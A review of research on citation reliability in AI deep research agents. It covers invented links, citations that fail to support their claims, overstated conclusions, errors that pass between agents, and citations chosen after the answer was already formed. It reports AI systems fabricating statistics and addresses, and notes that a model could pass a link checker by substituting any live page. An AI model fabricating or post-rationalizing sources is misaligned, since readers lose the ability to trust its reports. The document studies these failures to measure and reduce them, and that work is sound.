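Together, the two deep research systems invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. But Google's Gemini supplied almost three quarters of the deep research links, and OpenAI Deep Research invented a smaller share than six of the eight ordinary models. The higher combined rate therefore reflects Gemini more than deep research in general.

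Whether a failed link once worked can suggest how a system produces its citations. About 109 links from the four GPT models failed to open, and the archive had no copy of any of them. These models may have written some addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results, but Rao and colleagues could not inspect the systems to confirm this. About two thirds of OpenAI Deep Research's failed links had once worked, which is consistent with a system using real but outdated search results.

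Rao and colleagues' range of 3% to 13% for invented links is better read as an estimate than as the conservative lower bound they call it, because it could be too high as well as too low. The archive is incomplete, so a real page missing from it counts as invented. An invented address also doesn't always mean an invented document, because a model can garble the address of a real press release.

A larger test used 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. Among three newer models, 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed to open, compared with 8.5% of GPT-5.1's and 4.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude's failure rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine. The links came from records of the models' searches, so some may be search results that the answers didn't cite.

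### Repairing the links

Rao and colleagues also released urlhealth, an 83-line program that a model can call to label each of its links as live, dead, probably invented or unknown. In a trial with 435 of the expert questions, the models could check their citations, replace the bad ones and check again. By the tool's own classification, the share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

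The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because sites blocked it. When the researchers opened 600 of these links in a real browser, 89% led to a working site, although many of the pages were behind a paywall or another block. The tool also helps only if the model acts on the results. The small model GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, in one case over 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links still failed.

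A model can pass this tool's check by replacing a dead link with any live page. The trial showed that invented addresses are easy to remove, but it did not test whether the replacement pages supported the claims.

### Invented references in published papers

Authors and reviewers have let invented references into published research. Rao and colleagues cite an audit published in January 2026 by Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, which found invented references in 295 of 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading computational linguistics conferences. The share of papers with invented references rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

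Fabricated references are hard to spot because they look plausible. Samar Ansari examined 100 of them from 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference, and classed 66 as complete fabrications and 27 as partly false. All 100 had passed peer review. In a survey from another audit, GhostCite, 87% of researchers said they always verify AI-generated citations, but 42% copied reference entries without checking them, so at least some must have overstated how careful they were.

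### Whether the page supports the claim

A citation can link to a working, relevant page that doesn't support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions drawn from a set of 130. Their program paired each sentence in a report with its citations and fetched the cited pages. An LLM judge then assessed whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates.

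| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
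| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For these 11 models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% supported the claim. GPT-5.4 had almost perfect links but nearly the lowest rate of support, so working links and relevant pages are weak evidence that the claims are right. The three open-weight models produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of questions.

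Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points lower than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points lower than GPT-5.2. However, each model may have answered only 30 questions, since the success rates, such as 83.3%, 93.3% and 96.7%, are all multiples of one thirtieth.

### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues then limited how many tool calls two of the models could make. The table gives the share of citations that supported the claim.

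| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Over the same range, at least 92% of links opened and at least 92% of pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall in support to information overload, meaning that a model that has read many pages can still find relevant ones but mixes up which fact came from which page. They consider the contrast between stable links and falling support strong evidence for this explanation.

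The scoring rules could produce the same contrast without any overload. The judge fails a citation if the page contradicts the claim, if the fact is absent from the page, or if the judge is uncertain. More research probably leads to more detailed sentences, which have more ways to fail. If each detail independently has a 90% chance of being on the cited page, a sentence with five details passes only 59% of the time.

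Sentences that combine sources are a particular problem because the program judges each citation separately. Suppose a report states that Samsung and TSMC will both open plants in 2027 and cites a press release from each company. The two releases together establish the claim, but neither alone supports the whole sentence, so a strict judge would fail both. A report based on a hundred pages is likely to contain more such sentences than one based on two.

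The program also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If longer research leads a model to write more analysis between its citations, the program will check that analysis against a page cited only for the last fact. In all these cases the links would still open and the pages would be on topic.

The numbers are also a little odd for an overload effect. GPT-5.4's score fell 33 points between two and ten tool calls, when it had still read relatively little. In the main comparison, where the leading models made 73 to 211 tool calls, it scored 47.7%, higher than at any limit of ten or more. The paper doesn't give sample sizes for the limits. At two tool calls, GPT-5.4's score is consistent with a sample of as few as 14 citations, and Claude's with as few as five.

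Other evidence on overload is mixed. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) measured how often reports overstate their evidence. Systems that cited more documents overstated more (a correlation of 0.37), but within any one system the correlation was almost zero (0.03). This suggests that other differences between the systems explain the first correlation. The evidence is also indirect, because they measured overstatement rather than failed citations and counted documents cited rather than tool calls.

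Claude's steady decline is unlikely to be noise, so longer research probably lowers the share of citations that pass this test. It is still unclear whether the models also misread their sources more often. Sorting the failures into contradicted, absent and partly supported claims would help to answer this, as would checking each claim against all the sources in the report.

### Checking claims against every source

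In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues check each claim against every listed source. On 27 August 2025, they collected the answers that public search and deep research products gave to 303 questions, some on debated issues and others from experts. They split each answer into statements and built two grids, each with a row per statement and a column per source. One grid records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources an LLM judge found to support it.

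Comparing the grids gives two measures:

Citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all citations

Citation thoroughness = citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all pairs of a statement and a source that supports it

If an answer has seven citations, four of them correct, and the second grid shows ten supporting pairs, accuracy is 4 out of 7 (57%) and thoroughness is 4 out of 10 (40%). Accuracy is the same idea as citation precision. Thoroughness is stricter than citation recall, because if three sources support a statement, the answer has to cite all three to get full marks.

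Narayanan Venkit and colleagues summarize citation accuracy as 40% to 80%, although some of their results were lower. GPT-5's deep research mode reached 79%, and GPT-5 with ordinary search reached only 31%. The deep research mode listed more sources per answer (18 compared with 14), so extra sources did not prevent accurate citation. But You.com's ARI, which listed about 199 sources per answer, reached only 39%.

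The grids can also show when a claim has the wrong link but a good source elsewhere in the list. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that search products often cited an irrelevant page when a supporting one was available. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found similarly misplaced citations in ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. A substantial share of claims matched a cited page other than the one attached to them, and 14% to 53% were based on search results that the answer never cited. A failed citation is therefore weak evidence that the model made the claim up, though the reader still can't verify the claim from the link.

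### Why the scores differ so much

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) report higher scores in *DeepResearch Bench*. Their benchmark has 100 research tasks written by experts in 22 fields, which Rao and colleagues also used to compare ten systems. A judge model extracts each statement with its link, merges statements that repeat the same fact from the same page, fetches the page and decides whether it gives enough evidence for the statement. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet with search both scored about 94%, and a Perplexity search model scored lowest, at 39%.

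Three deep research products appear in both this benchmark and DeepTRACE, although OpenAI's was using a newer model by the DeepTRACE audit.

| Product | DeepResearch Bench | DeepTRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90% | 58% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 81% | 50% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78% | 79% |

DeepTRACE's text gives Gemini's score as 40%, but its results table gives 50%. With either figure, the ranking differs between the two tests, with Perplexity best in one and OpenAI in the other, so a stricter standard in DeepTRACE can't explain the whole difference. The tests also used different questions and different versions of the products.

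The same report can get very different scores depending on how partial support and unreadable pages are counted. Suppose a report has 100 citations. The checking program can't read ten of the cited pages, 60 fully support their claims, 20 support part of the claim and ten don't support it at all. If everything except full support counts as a failure, the score is 60%. Leaving out the unreadable pages raises it to 67%, and accepting partial support as well raises it to 89%.

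All three studies use yes-or-no verdicts, so the judge has to count partial support as either support or no support. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues leave out the roughly 15% of pages that their program could not read. Rao and colleagues object that DeepResearch Bench assumes its links can be opened, when 18.5% of those from Gemini Deep Research could not. A benchmark that ignores such links overrates a system that invents many of them.

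Error rates also depend on whether a study counts whole responses or individual statements, because one unsupported statement is enough to fail a response. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which 50% to 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported.

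The judges also make mistakes. In DeepTRACE, the judge's verdicts on support correlated at 0.62 with human verdicts, and *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) found no clear winner among eight judge models on a deliberately hard test. A difference of a few points between two systems may therefore mean little, and a system's score on one benchmark barely predicts its rank on another. The gap between relevance and support is more reliable, because Onweller and colleagues measured both on the same reports and found the gap in every leading model.

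### Newer models and overstated conclusions

None of these three studies tested models released in the second half of 2026. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, a newer model, gave more verifiable references when it reasoned for longer.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested even newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, but they examined whether a report's main conclusions are stronger than its sources justify. A conclusion can pass a citation check because the cited page supports it, and still mislead the reader if other cited pages show that it holds only under certain conditions. They call this smoothing.

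Their method extracts the main conclusions from a report. For each conclusion, one agent searches all the cited documents for supporting evidence, while another looks for anything that limits or contradicts the conclusion. The system groups the evidence by topic for a judge, which compares the evidence within each topic and scores the conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5 (a fundamentally misleading claim). The table gives the range of results over four sets of research questions.

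| System | Conclusions overstated (3 or higher) | Severely overstated (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| QUEST (open) | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 59–69% | 7–13% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 23–35% |

One report concluded that generating images from tokens looked more promising than an approach built around Stable Diffusion, an established image generator. It cited the paper on Emu3, a model that uses tokens. In that paper, Emu3 beat a version of Stable Diffusion in human ratings but scored lower on GenEval, an automatic test. Another cited paper also had results that limited the conclusion. Checking only whether the Emu3 paper contained support would have missed these results.

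The absolute percentages depend on how strict the judge is, and an agent told to look for counterevidence will usually find some. The differences between systems are more informative because all the systems were checked the same way. The gap between Gemini and GPT-5.6 is far too large to be noise, though Gemini also wrote the longest reports and cited two to five times as many documents.

Singha Roy and colleagues suggest that agents overstate partly because they don't read what they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and probably relied on extracts from its search tool for the rest, yet it had one of the lowest rates of overstatement. An agent can therefore draw fairly careful conclusions from extracts, but it will miss any condition or conflicting result that appears only in the full document.

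## At which step do claims lose their sources?

A citation in a finished report can fail because a subagent misread the page, or because the orchestrator dropped the right link or added a detail that no subagent reported. The report alone doesn't show which happened. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced such failures back through three open deep research systems. Most of the failures began in the last stages, when the system assembled the report. This was true in the best of the three systems even though the notes the orchestrator worked from contained far more mistakes than the text it wrote.

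### Testing one agent at a time

The three systems divide the work in similar ways. A searcher finds pages and shortens them to extracts or summaries, a researcher turns these into notes with citations, and an orchestrator turns the notes into a report. An ordinary citation check compares the final text with the cited pages. Hirsch and colleagues' local test instead compares each agent's text only with what that agent received, so an agent that accurately repeats a mistake in its input still passes.

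Suppose an orchestrator receives two notes about a chip plant. The first is that the plant will open in 2027, with a press release as the source. The second is that it will employ 3,000 people, with a newspaper as the source. The orchestrator can fail the local test in four ways.

| Error | Example | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | "The plant will open in March 2027", citing the press release | Neither note mentions March |
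| Reliance on uncited input | "The plant will open in 2027 and employ 3,000 people", when the note on jobs has no source | The orchestrator used a claim that nobody can trace |
| Uncited output | The same sentence with no citation, when both notes have sources | The orchestrator dropped both links |
| Insufficient citations | The same sentence citing only the press release | The link for the 3,000 jobs is missing |

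A language model, GPT-5 mini, carries out the test in five steps:

1. It copies out every passage in the input that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't establish all of it, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. It works out which citations belong to each passage, since a link at the end of a paragraph may cover several sentences.
3. It removes the passages without citations. If the rest no longer establish the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
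4. It looks for the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is uncited output.
5. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear in the sentence. If these no longer establish it, the citations are insufficient.

For example, suppose the sentence "The plant will open in 2027 and employ 3,000 people" links only to the press release. It passes the first three steps because the two notes together establish it and both have sources. It passes the fourth because it has a link. In the fifth step, the model sets aside the note on jobs because the sentence doesn't link to the note's source, a newspaper. The remaining note doesn't mention 3,000 people, so the verdict is insufficient citations.

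Extracts copied word for word get a simpler test, which is whether the full page supports them. An extract can leave out a condition that the reader needs.

To check the automatic test, Hirsch and colleagues had two graduate students label 50 sentences from one of the systems, with a third settling disagreements. The first two agreed well (kappa 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The test matched the final human label for 76% of sentences (kappa 0.62). A single verdict from the test is therefore fairly likely to be wrong, but large differences between agents are probably real.

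### Following a sentence back through the agents

To find where an error began, the program starts with a sentence in the final report that its cited pages don't support, and applies the local test to the agent that wrote it. If the sentence fails, the program attributes the error to that agent and stops. If the sentence passes, the program tests the agents that wrote the supporting passages, and repeats this step until it finds a failure or reaches an original page.

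Suppose the orchestrator had cited both the press release and the newspaper. Its sentence would pass, and the program would move back to the researcher's notes. The researcher wrote that the plant will open in 2027, but the press release says only that the company hopes to open it then. The note would fail the first step, so the program would record a hallucination by the researcher. Without the newspaper link, the program would stop at the orchestrator and miss the researcher's mistake.

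In one case, a search tool's summary included the claim that a new US Space Force office would put its tracking data into shared databases. None of the pages it summarized contained this claim. The researcher repeated it with the links that came with the summary, and the orchestrator passed both on, so readers saw the claim linked to real articles on the subject that didn't contain it.

Rewording can also make a fabricated claim harder to spot. In another case, a researcher made up a series of commands for scheduling computing capacity on Google's cloud service and cited the real documentation. The orchestrator condensed the commands into a general remark about scheduled limits and kept the link. An expert might have noticed that the commands don't exist, but the general remark contains much less to check.

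### Three open systems

Hirsch and colleagues studied the three open-source agents that ranked highest on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and William Lugoloobi's TrajectoryKit. They ran each agent on 20 of the benchmark's English questions and tested up to 10 of its sentences per question. The middle rows of the table give the share of each agent's output that failed the local test.

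| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall of the final report | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Extracts from single pages | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Searcher's summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's draft | No such agent | 61.6% | No such agent |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Final errors that began at the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
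| Hallucinations among final errors | 31% | 11% | 95% |

Agents that worked on one page at a time made the fewest mistakes. AI-Q's search summaries combine up to three pages and failed 62.0% of the time, while MS-Agent's cover one page each and failed 0.9% of the time. Combining pages is probably harder because the agent has to keep track of which fact came from which page. But different models wrote the two sets of summaries, so the number of pages may not explain the whole gap.

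MS-Agent's recall is low partly because of formatting. Its agents cite internal notes by code, and the orchestrator sometimes left these codes in the final report, where readers can't tell what they refer to. The check counts such a citation as missing, even when the note lists a good source.

TrajectoryKit's problem is more serious. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a real page that didn't contain it. TrajectoryKit's reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on the benchmark's measure of report quality, so the measure evidently does little to detect invented numbers.

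TrajectoryKit ran every agent on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. AI-Q used GPT-5.2 for its orchestrator and the much smaller Nemotron Nano 30B for its researchers. MS-Agent also gave its orchestrator the strongest model. Hirsch and colleagues think that weaker models explain most of the hallucinations. This is plausible, but they didn't run one system with the same strong model in every role, so they can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the role.

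### Why the orchestrator gets most of the blame

In AI-Q, the researchers' notes failed more than twice as often as the orchestrator's text. Yet of the 236 errors that the program traced from the final reports, 200 began at the orchestrator, 35 at a researcher and one at a searcher. Both results can be true because the failure rate covers a sample of everything the researchers wrote, including notes that never reached a report, while the tracing covers only errors that reached one.

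The tracing rule is also biased against the orchestrator. The program works backward and stops at the first failure, so when both agents made a mistake in the same claim, it records only the orchestrator's.

By a rough calculation, that rule can't explain the whole difference. Of every 100 final sentences that needed a citation, about 41 failed the ordinary check. About 35 of these failures began at the orchestrator and 6 at a researcher. The program traced no failure to the orchestrator in the other 65 sentences, and only 6 of those failed. If the orchestrator had picked notes at random and every mistake in them had mattered, about 46 of the 65 would have failed.

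So either the notes behind those sentences were much better than average, or many of the researchers' mistakes did no harm. Both are likely. GPT-5.2 may have skipped weak notes. A researcher can also fail the local test by stating something that is on the full page but was missing from the extracts it received, and then the final citation is still correct.

About 70% of the orchestrator's own errors were in citations rather than content. Its notes supported the sentence, but a link was missing. For example, the orchestrator paraphrased a note about Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders and left out the link to the letter. No later agent in AI-Q can restore a link that the orchestrator leaves out, whereas the orchestrator may still find another source for a claim if a researcher leaves out the link.

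### Two small fixes

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 questions. The first replaced the researchers' notes with the original extracts from the pages they cited. The second added a sentence to the orchestrator's prompt telling it not to use information without citations. The table gives the results with standard errors.

| | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
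|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI-Q | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Each change raised recall by about 5 points without clearly lowering quality. If the runs were independent, that difference would be only about one standard error. Using the same questions for each version should make the comparison more precise. But the unchanged system's recall was 58.7% on the first 20 questions and 64.5% on all 50, so the choice of questions alone affected recall by about as much as either change did.

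The added instruction changed the kind of citation error the orchestrator made. Sentences with no citation fell from 48% to 13% of its errors, but citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%. The other two kinds, reliance on uncited input and insufficient citations, must therefore have grown from about 22% to 47%. The orchestrator apparently attached more links but did not always include every source a sentence needed.

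A test of a much smaller model also supports giving the writer more of the original text. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), showing the model 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400 raised the share of cited claims supported by their sources from 45% to 58%. The share was also 58% when the model got the correct sources instead of the ones its search had found, so seeing enough of a page mattered more here than having the right page. The longer extracts didn't help the model cite more of the sources it should have found, because that depended on the search.

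### How losses add up

Suppose three agents handle a set of claims in turn, and each passes on 90% of the claims it receives with their meaning and sources intact. If the losses are independent, 73% of the original claims survive all three steps (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and only 12% would survive 20 steps. These figures would change if a loss at one step made losses at other steps more or less likely.

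Measured losses depend on the model and the task. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had models pass on a brief of twelve facts six times, with each seeing only the previous message. A strong model kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every message format. A model with 1.5 billion parameters kept 61% to 82%, an average of about 92% to 97% per handover. Its losses were not spread evenly, however. When it had to write in JSON, a structured data format, it lost 20% of the facts in the first message and less than 5 percentage points more over the next five.

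A strong model can therefore copy facts almost perfectly when told to copy them all. Research agents have to select, combine and reword what they read, which is riskier. Zeng cites a study of delegated work in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and attributes such drops to stages that transform the content. Faithful copying also preserves mistakes. When Zeng planted a wrong name halfway through the small model's chains, the error was still there three messages later in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format.

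In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested harder transformations. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields and asked them to make a change and then reverse it. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merge them again, which should restore the original ledger. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 81% of the content, Claude Opus 4.6 73% and GPT-5.4 72%, an average loss of about a quarter. Across all 19 models, the average loss was half.

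GPT-5.4 preserved 94.3% after the first change and reversal. Ten independent rounds at that rate would leave 56%, but it preserved 71.5%. A few rounds that each lost at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the total loss, and 45% of GPT-5.4's runs had no such round. The average loss is therefore a poor guide to any one document, since some stay almost intact and others are badly damaged.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. Altered content is probably worse in a cited report, because a changed figure may keep its link and look as well supported as before. Laban and colleagues didn't test citations, so this is an inference from how the documents changed. Giving four of the models basic tools for editing files and running code lowered their final scores by 6 points on average.

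In IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows*, Laban cautions that the experiment is a stress test and doesn't reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction. Few research reports go through 20 edits of this kind. The result is most relevant to systems that rewrite a report repeatedly, such as TrajectoryKit, whose orchestrator replaces the whole draft with each revision.

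Going back to the original material can prevent much of this loss. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had agents work out the hidden rules of small text games. Either one agent played eight rounds and remembered everything, or eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. All six models, including gpt-6.1-sol, learned less when the rounds were split among eight agents.

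Liu then let each agent read the full record of every earlier round before writing its note, while keeping the 300-character limit. In the games with the largest losses, this recovered 70% to 82% of what the chain had lost, so most of the loss came from summarizing earlier summaries rather than from the length limit. Instructions to record evidence or keep a structured list made little difference. The result is a further reason to let an orchestrator read extracts instead of relying only on notes, although learning a game is quite unlike researching a chip shortage.

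### Citing during or after writing

An orchestrator can cite its sources as it writes, or leave the citations to a later step, as Anthropic's system does with its CitationAgent. An agent that cites as it writes has the evidence at hand, but has to keep track of links while composing the text. An agent that adds citations later can work on one sentence at a time and search all the documents for support, but it has no record of where the writer got the claim, so it can only look for a page that matches the claim.

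*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on four datasets, mostly using Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The paper defines coverage as the share of the known correct sources that appear in the answer, and correctness as a single number combining citation precision and recall.

| Dataset | Coverage, citing during writing | Coverage, citing afterward | Correctness, citing during writing | Correctness, citing afterward |
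|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 99% | 27% | 26% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 27% | 74% | 94% | 75% |

Adding citations after writing gave higher coverage than citing during writing on every dataset, but on FEVER the citations made during writing were correct much more often. In a separate human evaluation, raters found every claim supported in 78% of answers with citations added afterward and 69% of answers with citations made during writing. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterward for most high-stakes work, and citing during writing when precision matters most.

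The evidence for this advice is weak. The paper defines coverage and recall in almost the same words, but they must measure different things, because a correctness of 94% on FEVER requires a recall of at least 89%, while the reported coverage is 27%. The definitions don't make the difference clear. The methods also differed in more than timing, since one that cited afterward searched repeatedly for evidence and checked it. Retrieval had a larger effect than timing on FEVER, where it raised the correctness of citing during writing from 27% to 77%.

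A system can also attach sources to the evidence before writing begins. In *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026), each claim in the notes comes with a citation marker. The writer only has to keep the marker with the claim, and software numbers the references later. *VeriTrace* (2026) shows the writer only the evidence chosen for its section, and a filter deletes any marker that points to a source the writer wasn't shown. The writer can still attach the wrong source from those it was shown.

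*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that, from the first search to the final report, systems should store a link between each claim and the exact passages that support or contradict it. It also warns that a reviewing agent often works from the same evidence as the writer, so it confirms the report's consistency but misses earlier errors. A reviewer that saw only the researcher's notes would have approved the false claim about the Space Force's databases.

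### Correct citations to sources the model didn't use

The local test finds passages that could support a sentence, but it doesn't show whether the model used them. In one example from AI-Q, the orchestrator described a Japanese study on how much consumers would pay for safer food and included points that weren't in its notes. Some of these points appear in the cited article, which the orchestrator hadn't received. They may have come from its training.

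Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. A correct citation is also faithful if the model retrieved the document and the document influenced what the model wrote.

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Germany, and one of the documents it retrieves states that the capital is Berlin. If the model takes its answer from that document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model answers from memory and then looks for a document that agrees, it produces the same answer and citation, but the citation is unfaithful even though it is correct. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. A model that matches words carelessly may even cite a document about Berlin's nightlife, in which case the citation is incorrect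 as well as unfaithful.

Wallat and colleagues consider citations added in a separate step unfaithful by design, because they don't reflect how the model produced the answer. This seems slightly too strong when the later step uses documents the model also read, since it may happen to cite the one the model relied on, though nothing in the method makes that likely.

To test for post-rationalization, researchers had Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model designed to cite its sources, answer questions from Wikipedia passages. They then copied a short phrase from each answer into another document and asked again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

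Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with and without the planted phrase. The model cited documents it had already cited 79% to 90% of the time with the phrase and 100% of the time without it. This shows that the 55% figure is weak evidence, because a model is likely to cite such documents again anyway.

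Planting the phrase in relevant but uncited documents moved the citation for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set of web pages. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still available.

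These rates are far below the 57% for Command R+, but the two studies used different models, phrases and scoring rules. What the test measures is also debatable. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the planted words are in the document, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The cartoon summary still doesn't establish who played the Joker in the film, so this citation is incorrect as well as unfaithful. The experiments show that matching words can lead a model to cite a document, but not how many correct citations point to documents that the model never used.

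Training models to answer correctly doesn't seem to improve their citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None was detectably better than the original model, and one was 3 points worse on the web pages. The study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search. The result isn't surprising, because the reward didn't depend on whether the citations were right.

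A correct citation is enough for a reader who wants to confirm a single fact. If the press release gives the plant's opening date, it doesn't matter whether the model got the date there or learned it in training. Faithfulness matters more when readers treat a citation as evidence of how the system reached its conclusion. Suppose a model learned in training that the plant will open in 2027. It then finds an old article that gives the same year and a newer one that gives 2028, and cites only the old one. The old article supports the claim, but the search did not influence the answer.

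Several correct citations can mislead in the same way if the model selected them to fit an answer it had already generated. Wallat and colleagues are most concerned about law and medicine, where a document may be too complex for readers to judge whether it supports the claim, so they have to trust that the model based its answer on the document. Unfaithful citations also make a report harder to correct. If a journal retracts a study that a medical report cites, removing the study from the system's sources may leave the conclusion unchanged, because the model never relied on it.

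## How far can an automated citation check be trusted?

A citation checker is a program, usually built around a language model, that decides whether a cited page supports a claim. Most figures on citation quality in deep research come from such checkers, so the figures include the checkers' mistakes. In recent tests, checkers' verdicts matched human verdicts on roughly 70% to 90% of claims. That is accurate enough for choosing which citations a person should read first. But when a checker flags a citation as unsupported, the flag is often wrong, especially if most of the citations are good.

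### Six steps and their typical errors

Suppose a report states that a new chip plant will open in 2027 and employ 3,000 people. It cites a press release for the date and a newspaper for the number of jobs. A checker must complete six steps to reach a verdict, and each can go wrong.

| Step | Typical error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Split the text into claims | The claim loses its subject | "It will open in 2027" no longer names the plant |
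| Match claims to citations | A link covers the wrong sentences | The checker tests an analyst's forecast against the press release |
| Fetch the page | The page is behind a paywall or has changed | The company has since moved the date to 2028 |
| Find the passage | The checker cuts the page short | The date is in the last paragraph |
| Run the entailment test | The checker mistakes an inference for a statement | The page mentions equipment ordered for 2027, but no opening date |
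| Decide | The checker judges two sources separately | One page has the date and the other has the jobs, so both citations fail |

Splitting a text into separate claims is hard because sentences depend on their neighbors. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) gathered test cases from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and used a language model to remove statements that could not be verified on their own, which were about 42% of the total. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", where "this" could not be identified. Software faults can also make claims impossible to check. Jeong's (2026) audit of biomedical citations, *OpenBioRQ*, found that an extraction bug had reduced about 11% of the claims to bare fragments of references. The judge marked them unsupported because they gave it nothing to assess.

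Even a complete sentence can mislead a checker, because people write sentences for readers, not for search. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems. A sentence may include the writer's own additions, which the source was never meant to support. It may describe the finding from a different viewpoint than the source does, or join several statements, so that the search finds evidence for only one of them. The paper's system first rewrites each sentence to keep only the part the citation covers, start with "The study" and link separate statements with "and".

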